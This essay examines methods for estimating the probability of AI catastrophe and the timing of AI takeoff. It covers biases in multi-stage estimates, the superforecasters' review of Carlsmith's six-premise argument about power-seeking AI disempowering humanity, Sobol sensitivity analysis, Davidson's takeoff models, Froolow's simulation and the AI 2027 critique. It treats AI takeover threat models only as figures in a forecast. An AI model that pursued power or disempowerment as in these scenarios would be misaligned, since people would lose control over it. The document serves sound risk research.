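In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge lists of alternatives. They gave people fault trees, which were diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, and varied which branches appeared and how they were presented. People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. They also thought a cause was more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

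A complete tree has a branch for "all other causes". If an experimenter removes a branch, such as the one for the battery, its probability should move to "all other causes", because dead batteries are still just as common. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) confirms that only part of the probability moves. It tested several explanations and found that the main one is availability, meaning that people give too little probability to causes that do not come to mind.

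The car experiments support one side of the dispute about survival stories. Dung doubted that anyone could put a sensible number on "anything else", and the experiments suggest that the number people do give will tend to be too small. The same applies to ways of being destroyed. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass his six premises, and he had to estimate that without a list of them. The experiments give a reason to suspect that his addition is too small, but they don't show by how much.

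Dividing a branch has the opposite effect, which is central to the *support theory* that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. According to the theory, people judge an event more probable when its description spells out the different ways it could happen, and when they judge each way separately, the probabilities add up to an even higher total. Suppose an analyst would give misuse of AI a 10% chance as a single route, but gives 7% to misuse by criminals and 7% to misuse by governments in cases where criminals have not struck first. The total is now 14%, though the analyst has learned nothing new about either group.

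An analyst who makes a long list of routes to catastrophe therefore gives too much probability to the routes divided finely and too little to the ones nobody thought of. Which error is larger depends on the list, so the laboratory results don't show that disjunctive arguments are generally too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### What happens when the analyst multiplies

A forecaster might put the probability of some catastrophe at 10% when asked directly, but give probabilities for its stages that multiply to 3%. Yudkowsky would suspect that the stage probabilities are too low, while a psychologist who had just read about the spinners would suspect that the 10% is too high. The gap fits both explanations equally well, so only a case with a known answer can show which is right.

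Fischhoff's experiment is such a case, because he also asked people about single spinners. Their answers were close to the measured sizes of the black sectors, though they somewhat overestimated the smallest ones. Multiplying those answers would have brought most people much nearer to the truth than their direct estimates of the whole event, which were badly wrong.

But the errors that worry Yudkowsky can hardly arise with a set of spinners. People can see each black sector, so they have no reason to default to a cautious 50%. The spinners are independent, so there is nothing to condition on. And there is only one way to get three blacks, so nobody can overlook another route. The experiment shows that multiplying gives more accurate estimates than intuition when people know the parts, but it doesn't show whether they know the parts of a forecast about AI.

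In the 1990s Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong also tested splitting on harder questions. They asked people to estimate factual quantities, either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse. This is roughly what one would expect, since each component has its own error. If six stage probabilities are each too low by a tenth of their value, the product is too low by almost half, and if each is too high by a tenth, the product is 77% too high. Splitting is worth that risk only when people can judge the parts considerably better than the whole.

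People are certainly unsure of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it is less clear that the probabilities of its parts are easier to estimate. An economist may know a lot about incentives to use AI, but nobody has relevant experience of an AI system that has already caused a trillion dollars of damage and is still gaining power.

Work on the conjunction fallacy also suggests one reason errors in the parts could lean in a particular direction. Costello and Watts explain the fallacy by supposing that people follow probability theory but with random noise. In a simple version, a person judges how likely an event is by recalling past cases, and misremembers one case in ten. An event that happens 90% of the time will then seem to happen 82% of the time, and one that happens 20% of the time will seem to happen 26%. Noise of this kind would be a psychological cause of the shift towards 50%.

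### Soares's two totals

There is little evidence about AI itself. The closest thing to a direct test of whether the number of stages affects the estimate is in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Soares estimated probabilities for two versions of the same argument. He got 77% for the three-stage version and 69% for the six-stage version.

The gap is small enough that rounding could explain it, and he had already seen the 77% when he chose the six figures. Carlsmith's own two versions differ slightly in the opposite direction. Two people who each gave one pair of estimates, knowing what was at stake, provide little evidence about a general bias.

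### The superforecasters' review

In a larger exercise, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting events, to review Carlsmith's report. They first gave their probabilities individually, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and revised their answers in May 2023. The table shows their median for each step beside Carlsmith's 2021 figures.

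| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps imply a 42% chance that people will have good reason to use powerful systems that are hard to make safe, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. Their low overall probability comes from the later steps, above all from the 5% for disempowerment. A forecaster drifting towards the middle of the scale would not have given 5%. The last step is partly an ethical question, because it depends on how bad a permanent loss of human control would be. Replacing their 40% for this step with Carlsmith's 95% raises the overall probability only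 to 0.5%.

Their stated 1% is five times the product of their medians, but this gap doesn't directly measure the bias, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three consistent forecasters judge two steps. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second gives 90% and 20%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, and the gap is more than fourfold.

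The survey also asked respondents whether the product of their figures differed from the probability they would have given directly. This is the right comparison, but someone who has just calculated the product may well anchor their "direct" answer to it.

### Why 1% and 6% answer different questions

The same superforecasters gave a 6% probability to existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. That question differs in almost every respect from the one they gave 1%, so the difference between the two figures does not show that splitting the event into six stages lowered their estimate sixfold.

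| | The 1% estimate | The 6% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2070 | 2200 |
| Arrival of the technology | Part of what they had to estimate | Taken for granted |
| Kind of system | APS systems | AGI |
| Route | All six of Carlsmith's premises | Any loss of control of AGI |

We can remove one of these differences. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the probability that AGI arrives by then *and* leads to such a catastrophe by 2200 is about 40% of 6%, or 2.4%. This reduces the gap from sixfold to less than threefold. The remaining gap includes the effects of the 130 extra years, any route to catastrophe that bypasses Carlsmith's premises, and the different kinds of system. It may also include some bias from splitting the event into stages, but we can't isolate that bias using these numbers.

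A longer deadline and a broader outcome can change an estimate greatly without any bias. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%.

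The study also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. If reasoning in steps always produced low estimates, one would expect the opposite. A reader of the study's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out a likely reason. The concerned group began its account of its own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised that position. The concerned group had apparently treated survival as the outcome that requires many steps, as Soares does. The study had 22 participants who weren't chosen at random, so it can't show whether this way of framing the problem influenced their estimates or resulted from their existing worries.

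### How to ask, and how to measure the bias

Some practical advice follows even without a measurement of the bias. An analyst who wants both a direct estimate and a product of stage probabilities should get them from different people, or ask for the direct estimate first, so that the product cannot serve as an anchor. The analyst should multiply each person's stage probabilities together before taking a median across people. Forecasters should write down what "anything else" might contain before estimating its probability, because they underrate causes that don't come to mind. Anyone who publishes a chain should always print the product, because readers who see only the six stage probabilities will imagine an overall probability that is much too high. Fischhoff drew a similar lesson for explaining small risks to the public.

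To measure the bias, researchers could randomly assign several hundred forecasters to different versions of one question. One group would estimate the event's probability directly, others would estimate it in three or six stages, and another would estimate the probabilities of the ways it could fail to happen. Every group would get the same event, deadline and background reading. If the event were a catastrophe by 2070, the experiment would show how much the form of the question changes the answer, but not which answer is most accurate.

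For this, the researchers need events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two. A suitable chain might start with a company releasing a new model, followed by outside testers reporting a dangerous ability in it and the company then restricting access. Testing forecasts of rare events takes many questions. If the staged forecasts average 5% and the true rate is 10%, 200 independent questions should produce about 20 events instead of the predicted 10, and chance would usually move the count by only about four. Questions about AI are rarely independent, so a real study would need more of them.

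The same study could also test for the error Yudkowsky considered most basic, which is failing to condition fully on earlier stages. Researchers would ask one group how likely the second stage is if the first happens. Whenever the first stage did happen, they would ask a fresh group how likely the second stage now is. The second group would also know *how* the first stage happened, which might raise some estimates and lower others, but these differences should roughly cancel over many questions. If the second group's estimates were still higher on average, and more accurate, then people who only imagine a stage would be adjusting too little for it. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask its participants how the events in its questions depend on one another, but lists this as something it would like to find out.

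## Varying the numbers in a model

Nobody can say how far off the stage probabilities in an argument about AI are likely to be until researchers test staged forecasts against known outcomes. But an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much such errors would matter, by measuring how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. If the conclusion stays the same for every defensible value of an input, the analyst doesn't need to settle which value is right.

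### One input at a time

The analyst first gives each input a defensible range, preferably before seeing how that input affects the answer. The range can come from past data, published estimates or separate interviews with experts. The analyst then moves each input in turn from the bottom of its range to the top while holding the others at their starting values.

Carlsmith's six steps are a good example because nine reviewers each gave their own figure for every step. The ranges below run from the second-lowest to the second-highest of the nine figures. Each row varies one step and holds the other five at Carlsmith's values.

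| Step | Carlsmith | Range | Total probability as this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 30% to 77% | 2.4% to 6.1% |
| Incentives | 80% | 50% to 90% | 3.2% to 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% to 75% | 1.9% to 9.6% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% to 90% | 2.4% to 7.1% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% to 90% | 2.6% to 11.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 70% to 98% | 3.8% to 5.3% |

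Varying the probability of disempowerment changes the total most, by 9 percentage points, and varying that of the last step changes it least. These differences come entirely from the ranges. Halving any one of the six probabilities halves their product, so if every range ran from a twentieth below Carlsmith's figure to a twentieth above it, all six steps would change the total equally.

The analyst should also look for the value at which the conclusion changes. Suppose a funder would change its plans if the total exceeded 10%. If only the disempowerment estimate changed, it would have to rise from 40% to 78%, which is inside its range. If only the alignment difficulty estimate changed, it would have to reach 78%, which is just outside its range. Raising any one of the other four estimates to 100% would not bring the total above 10%.

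### Changing all the inputs together

Changing one step at a time keeps the total probability between 1.9% and 11.6%. If alignment difficulty and disempowerment rise together, the total passes 10% when each reaches 56%. With all six steps at the bottom of their ranges the total is 0.09%, and with all six at the top it is 41%.

The six steps are unlikely to all sit at the same end of their ranges, so an analyst can also use *Monte Carlo sampling* to estimate how common the combinations in between are. A computer draws a random value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates the output, and repeats this thousands of times. If the distributions are right, the share of runs above 10% is an estimate of the probability that the total exceeds 10%.

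Analysts often rank the inputs in such a sample by the *first-order Sobol index*. For an input X and an output Y, it is:

S = Var(E[Y given X]) / Var(Y)

E stands for an average and Var for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. To calculate the numerator, one fixes X at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of X. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the output's total variance. Its usual form requires independent inputs.

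A simple model might multiply two independent inputs, X and Z, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four possible outputs are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1056. The average output is 0.05 when X is 0.1 and 0.45 when X is 0.9. Those two averages have a variance of 0.04, so the index for X is 0.04/0.1056, or 38%. The index for Z is the same.

The two indices add up to 76%. The remaining 24% comes from an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of changing X depends on the value of Z. One-at-a-time tests cannot detect it. If both inputs start at 0.1, raising either one alone adds 0.08 to the output. Raising both gives an output of 0.81, not the 0.17 that the separate effects would suggest. A second measure, the *total-effect index*, also counts every interaction that involves an input. It is 62% for both X and Z.

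If each probability in Carlsmith's chain is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range and the six vary independently, the Sobol index is 27% for alignment difficulty, 24% for disempowerment, 15% for high-impact failure, 12% for feasibility, 5% for incentives and 2% for catastrophe. Interactions account for the remaining 16%, allowing for rounding. Alignment difficulty now ranks above disempowerment, reversing their order in the table. The table measured both from Carlsmith's 40%, whereas the Sobol index uses the whole range, and the range for disempowerment is slightly narrower relative to its midpoint. An analyst who can fund a study of only one step should treat these two as tied.

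### Davidson's models of rapid AI progress

The same methods apply to models with many more inputs. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built a model of *AI takeoff*, the period in which AI approaches and passes human ability. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the model, in which capabilities rise continuously with more computing power for training and with work on better algorithms. Its main output is the time between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his prediction as about three years.

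The length of takeoff, from 20% to full automation, depends mainly on a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) full automation needs than 20% automation does. The speed is how fast effective compute grows, which depends on investment and on how much of the research AI can do by itself. If, for illustration, the distance is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold every nine months, takeoff lasts three years. Varying only the distance, from a factor of 100 to a factor of a million, gives 1.5 to 4.5 years. Varying only the time for tenfold growth, from 4.5 to 18 months, gives 1.5 to 6 years. Varying both gives nine months to nine years.

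Davidson's full model has many other inputs. The research organisation Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where readers can enter their own values. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the site. The developers found that some inputs matter much more than others, and gave the five most influential the main sliders. The site's *Monte Carlo analysis* lists results from sampling the inputs according to Davidson's beliefs, with a median training requirement for AGI of about 10³⁶ calculations using 2022 algorithms.

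| Output | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of 20% automation | 2027 | 2038 | 2088 |
| Year of full automation | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Years from 20% to full automation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |

Takeoff therefore lasts less than 13 years in at least nine runs out of ten, but less than three years in only about half. The dates are much less certain than the duration. Subtracting one median year from the other gives five years instead of the median duration of 2.9, because the run in the middle for one date is usually not in the middle for the other. The mean duration does equal the difference between the mean dates, and it is 5.1 years because a few very long takeoffs raise it.

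In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and colleagues modelled a narrower possibility, in which AI systems speed up AI research by improving algorithms, without needing more chips. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

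The model's results depend mostly on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, how much room algorithms have left to improve, and a quantity called *r*, which Davidson regards as hugely important. This quantity is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, improvements get slower.

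A simplified version shows how strongly the result depends on *r*. In this version, the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Value of *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
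| 0.75 | 26% longer | 35 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4.4 months |

To find out whether ten doublings would fit into a year, one can again look for the value of *r* at which the answer flips. That value is about 0.95 if the first doubling takes one month and about 1.23 if it takes two. So a researcher who establishes that *r* is 1.1 still can't answer the question without knowing how long the first doubling takes.

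### Uncertainty about the stage probabilities themselves

Random sampling raises a special problem when the inputs are probabilities. Let X be the probability of a chain's first stage and Y the probability of the second stage given the first. The analyst is unsure of both, so each has a range of possible values. The probability that both stages happen is the average of the product, E[XY], which can differ from the product of the averages, E[X]E[Y].

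The difference is the *covariance*, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

Cov(X,Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] − E[X]E[Y] + E[X]E[Y]. The last two terms cancel, so:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, so that both average 0.5.

| How X and Y vary | Possible products | Covariance | Average product |
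|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01, 0.09, 0.09, 0.81 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Together | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| In opposite directions | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.09 |

Each stage has the same average in all three rows, yet the answer ranges from 9% to 41%. The effect grows with the length of the chain. Six stages of this kind give an average of 1.6% if they vary independently and 27% if they all vary together.

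Conditioning the second stage on the first gives the same answer without simulation. If X and Y vary together, the first stage usually happens in futures where both are 0.9. The second stage is therefore 82% likely if the first happens, and the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

### Froolow's simulated worlds

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow applied random sampling to a version of Carlsmith's argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest about the future of AI. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that AGI would be invented. It also added a step requiring that nobody deliberately directs the AGI to do something catastrophic, because the contest asked about AI that escapes human control.

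The average answers for the six steps were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. Froolow thought this figure concealed how widely the respondents disagreed, so he simulated 5,000 imaginary worlds. For each world, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. A world might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a hostile system.

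About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Most of the risks were low because a single low answer pulls the whole product down and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the product. The two-stage example is skewed in the same way, since three of its four independent combinations fall well below the mean of 0.25.

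Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is the *geometric mean of odds* across these worlds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. This method gives very low probabilities a lot of influence. For two worlds with risks of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%. The ordinary average of Froolow's 5,000 worlds was about 9.65%, six times his headline figure.

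Froolow took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that reasonable estimates imply many alien civilisations, yet we see none. Those estimates multiply several very uncertain numbers, so the average number of civilisations can be huge even if there is a good chance that there are none. Froolow borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so an empty sky should not be surprising.

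The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. The Drake equation, which Sandberg and colleagues were analysing, produces a number of civilisations, and one can ask separately how likely that number is to be zero, whereas Froolow's model already produces a probability of catastrophe. If a fair coin toss determines whether that probability is 3% or 33%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 18%.

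### What readers objected to

Several readers argued for this reason that decisions should use the ordinary average. One imagined a bet that pays only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, so the probability of winning is either 1% or 49%. Over many such bets a player would win 25% of the time, and should accept a bet that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, and a player who used it would turn down this bet, even though it is worth $5 on average.

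If Froolow's worlds really are the possibilities, his results also imply that the overall probability is higher than 1.6%. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves.

Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, which many forecasters favour for combining different people's opinions, and that he cared more about the distribution than about any average. He compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% annual risk of fire. Suppose the buyer then learns that a careless electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those houses have a 50% risk while the rest have 1%. The average is still 10% if the electrician wired about 18% of them, but the buyer now has a good reason to find out who wired this one. Froolow likewise wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI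 is high or low.

This is a good argument for research, but it assumes the simulated worlds correspond to real differences that someone could discover. Another reader pointed out that the survey can't show whether they do. One respondent may answer 50% because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss, and another because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and can't tell which. Research would help the second person far more than the first, but the survey records the same number for both.

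Other readers objected that the sampling breaks the links between a person's answers. In one reader's example, Aida assigns 10% to each of six stages and Bjorn assigns 99% to each. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer picks one of their answers at random separately for each stage, the average falls to 2.6%. As in the earlier covariance result, the average falls because the sampling removes the covariance that comes from Aida's general optimism and Bjorn's general pessimism.

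Froolow agreed that this was the strongest objection. He found some correlation between answers in his survey, mostly involving the step about alignment, but not enough to make him abandon the method. When he multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, instead of mixing answers from different respondents, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%. Missing answers may account for a little of the difference. He thought an error of this size was tolerable when people were already uncertain by a factor of ten, but mixing the answers had lowered the ordinary average by nearly half.

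It is less clear whether an analyst should preserve these correlations. If they reflect a real common cause, such as sudden progress that makes several steps more likely, removing them gives the wrong answer. If they reflect only the respondents' temperaments, mixing the answers might cancel some of the bias. An analyst cannot determine which is true from the survey data.

The third complaint was that Carlsmith's model is unusually conjunctive, so a low probability at any step makes the world look safe. Froolow replied that he had searched for published models with probabilities and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that used the same structure. He thought people who considered the danger disjunctive should publish their own model. That was fair, but the lack of a rival model is not evidence for the one he used. Applying his method to a long list of requirements for survival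 would produce mostly doomed worlds, because a low probability for any one requirement would make survival look unlikely. When he merged some steps to make a four-step version, the geometric mean was largely unchanged and very safe worlds became somewhat less common.

The added step about deliberate misuse creates another problem, which Froolow partly acknowledged. On average, respondents gave a 37.5% chance that somebody would direct the AGI to do something catastrophic. A simulated world where such misuse is nearly certain counts as "low-risk", because an AI that destroyed humanity there would probably be following someone's directions rather than out of control.

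His claim that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3% also depends on which answers he used. It holds narrowly in the full survey, but the share of worlds below 3% was about 35% to 40% in both of his main sensitivity tests, one using only the self-described experts and the other using adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. When a reader suggested dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to roughly 7%. The asymmetry between low and high answers survived all of these tests, unlike the 1.6% estimate and the "more likely than not" claim.

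### Narrow ranges and false precision

Froolow also ran a test in which he randomly varied each of Carlsmith's figures by up to 1%. As he expected, the results stayed very close to Carlsmith's original estimate. He meant the test as a check on his calculations, but it also shows how easily narrow ranges can make an estimate look robust. Even a careful analyst can set ranges that are too narrow. If each of six ranges has an independent 90% chance of containing the right value, the chance that all six do is only 53%.

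Running more simulations cannot fix a bad range. With 5,000 runs, the random error in Froolow's 51% is about 0.7 percentage points, but that measures only how well the computer sampled the survey. A reader of the 2025 paper on software explosions made a similar complaint, accepting that crude estimates can be useful but saying that Davidson had not stressed their crudeness enough. The reader also objected to his describing the paper as an evaluation of "exactly how dramatic" the explosion would be. Davidson replied that people could say much the same of earlier work on takeoff, and that his paper had similar or more disclaimers.

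### Practice in 2026

These problems remain common among professional AI risk modelers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts and compare two leading methods, which some of them helped develop. One method breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the size of the harm. Experts estimate how much AI changes each of these, partly from its scores on tests of hacking ability. Analysts fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the estimates for each probability, then use Monte Carlo sampling to produce a range for the annual damage.

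Most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so the chances of success at different steps tend to rise together. Modelling these correlations is hard because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Each correlation also needs its own estimate, which may be so uncertain that including it doesn't improve the model.

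The other method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. This makes the dependence between events explicit, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Participants at the workshop doubted that current data justify so much detail. They worried that more detailed models give a false sense of accuracy, and thought it better to combine several weak sources of evidence into estimates that are right to within a factor of ten.

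An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. Workshop participants therefore proposed sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for checking a model against outcomes. If large changes in an input barely affect the result, errors in that input matter less. Participants also suggested calculating *Shapley values*, which divide responsibility for an output among the inputs, and seeing whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong about the world. Some models fail because their conclusions change substantially within the plausible range of the inputs.

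Researchers can check some inputs directly. In *uplift studies*, they measure how much better novices perform a task, such as hacking into a computer, with access to an AI system than without it. The results can replace or correct an expert's guess about one step in a model, though the whole chain remains untested. Participants also wanted modellers to record the evidence for each input and their confidence in it, so that they know which inputs to revise when a much more capable system or a new kind of attack appears.

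## Varying the form of a model

Sensitivity analysis changes the numbers in a formula but leaves the formula alone. Consider the claim that enough AI researchers could make AI research a thousand times faster without any more computing power. A simple model of research might be:

research speed = labourᵃ × compute¹⁻ᵃ

With compute fixed, a thousandfold speed-up needs a million times more labour if *a* is 0.5, and 10¹⁵ times more if *a* is 0.2. These amounts are absurd, but some amount of labour is always enough, so the claim holds for every value of *a* between 0 and 1. An analyst who tried ten thousand of those values would call the claim robust. But perhaps every new idea needs an experiment of a fixed size. In that case, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use, and the claim is false whatever numbers the analyst chooses. The first result was *falsely robust* because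 it depended on a structural assumption that the analyst never varied.

### Running every defensible combination

*Multiverse analysis* varies the form of a model as well as its inputs. The method began in psychology as a response to findings that other teams could not reproduce. The analyst lists each choice that a competent person could have made differently, such as which data to include or which curve to fit, along with the defensible options for each. A computer then runs every combination, so four choices with three options each produce 81 analyses. The analyst reports all 81 results, then compares runs that differ in only one choice to see which choices cause the spread in results.

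In one well-known case, a 2014 study found that hurricanes with female names killed more people than those with male names. Other researchers then ran thousands of plausible variations of the analysis on the same data and found that the original estimate was an extreme outlier.

### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a forecast of when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, was one of the main forecasters.

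The simpler of the forecast's two methods extended the doubling trend in AI agents' *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. The forecast used the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, instead of 50%. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and calculated when the horizon would reach a level that implied a superhuman coder. One forecaster set that level at 1.5 months of work and Lifland set it at ten years. The model gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

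In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. One of its complaints was that this curve gives an early date almost regardless of where it starts. The claim is easy to check. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, the time for *n* doublings is:

T + dT + d²T + … = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

The model's central values are 4.5 for T and 0.9 for *d*, so the total cannot exceed 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach ten working years, or about 20,000 hours.

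| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Dividing the starting horizon by 60 billion delays the date by more than 13 years under steady doubling, but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve. titotal was therefore right about that curve. The complete forecast was less extreme because it also gave weight to slower curves. When a Reddit user ran the original simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035.

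The original model drew many of its inputs at random but fixed *d* at 0.9 in every run that used the accelerating curve, so the random sampling could not show how much the results depended on *d*. Raising *d* to 0.95 would have moved the point of infinity from 45 months to 90.

titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend as a fit to the past data, while endorsing none of them.

| Curve | Date of 1.5-month horizon | Date of ten-year horizon |
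|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI also speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at ten hours | Never | Never |

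This is a small multiverse analysis with two choices, the curve and the threshold. Switching thresholds moves the date by at most four years, although one threshold is 80 times the other. Switching curves moves it by up to nine years or rules the event out. The earliest dates have already passed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at Anthropic still used their models mainly as assistants, which suggests that the company did not have a superhuman coder.

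### The authors' reply

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They liked the section on the six curves, admitted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. But they rejected the test with tiny starting values. They argued that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On that principle, the starting value matters a great deal. If we extend their curve backwards, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and 159 years to reach 15 minutes.

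This answers the nanosecond test well but ordinary measurement error less well. If the people who timed the tasks overestimated every length by the same factor, the starting horizon would be wrong but the observed doubling time would still be right. A true starting horizon of 5 minutes instead of 15 would then delay the ten-year horizon by seven months under steady doubling, and by little more than one month on the accelerating curve.

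The forecasters expected acceleration for two main reasons. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and the horizon can only become infinite at a finite level of computing power if its growth eventually becomes faster than exponential. Second, they argued that long tasks depend on shared skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on some long tasks should carry over to others.

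Neither argument implies that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting now. The reply concedes that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland also tested the curve against his intuition by estimating how hard various jumps would be, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He says the curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he found no better curve that was as simple.

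Another way to test a curve is to run it backwards and compare it with the past. The accelerating curve did badly at first, partly because of a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research. Fixing the bug made the accelerating curve fit much better and the exponential one fit worse. The authors admitted that this result was luck, since they hadn't run the test before publishing.

Fixing that bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix and the other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

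The forecasters' next model kept the same function, with a central *d* of 0.92, but tied it to effective compute instead of the calendar. Each doubling of the horizon now needs a smaller multiplication of effective compute than the last. The horizon becomes infinite at a particular level of compute, and that date moves later if investment or algorithmic progress slows down. The critique changed the forecast a good deal, and the new dates were later overall, but the forecasters still decided that 45% had been too little weight for acceleration.

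### Two answers about computing power

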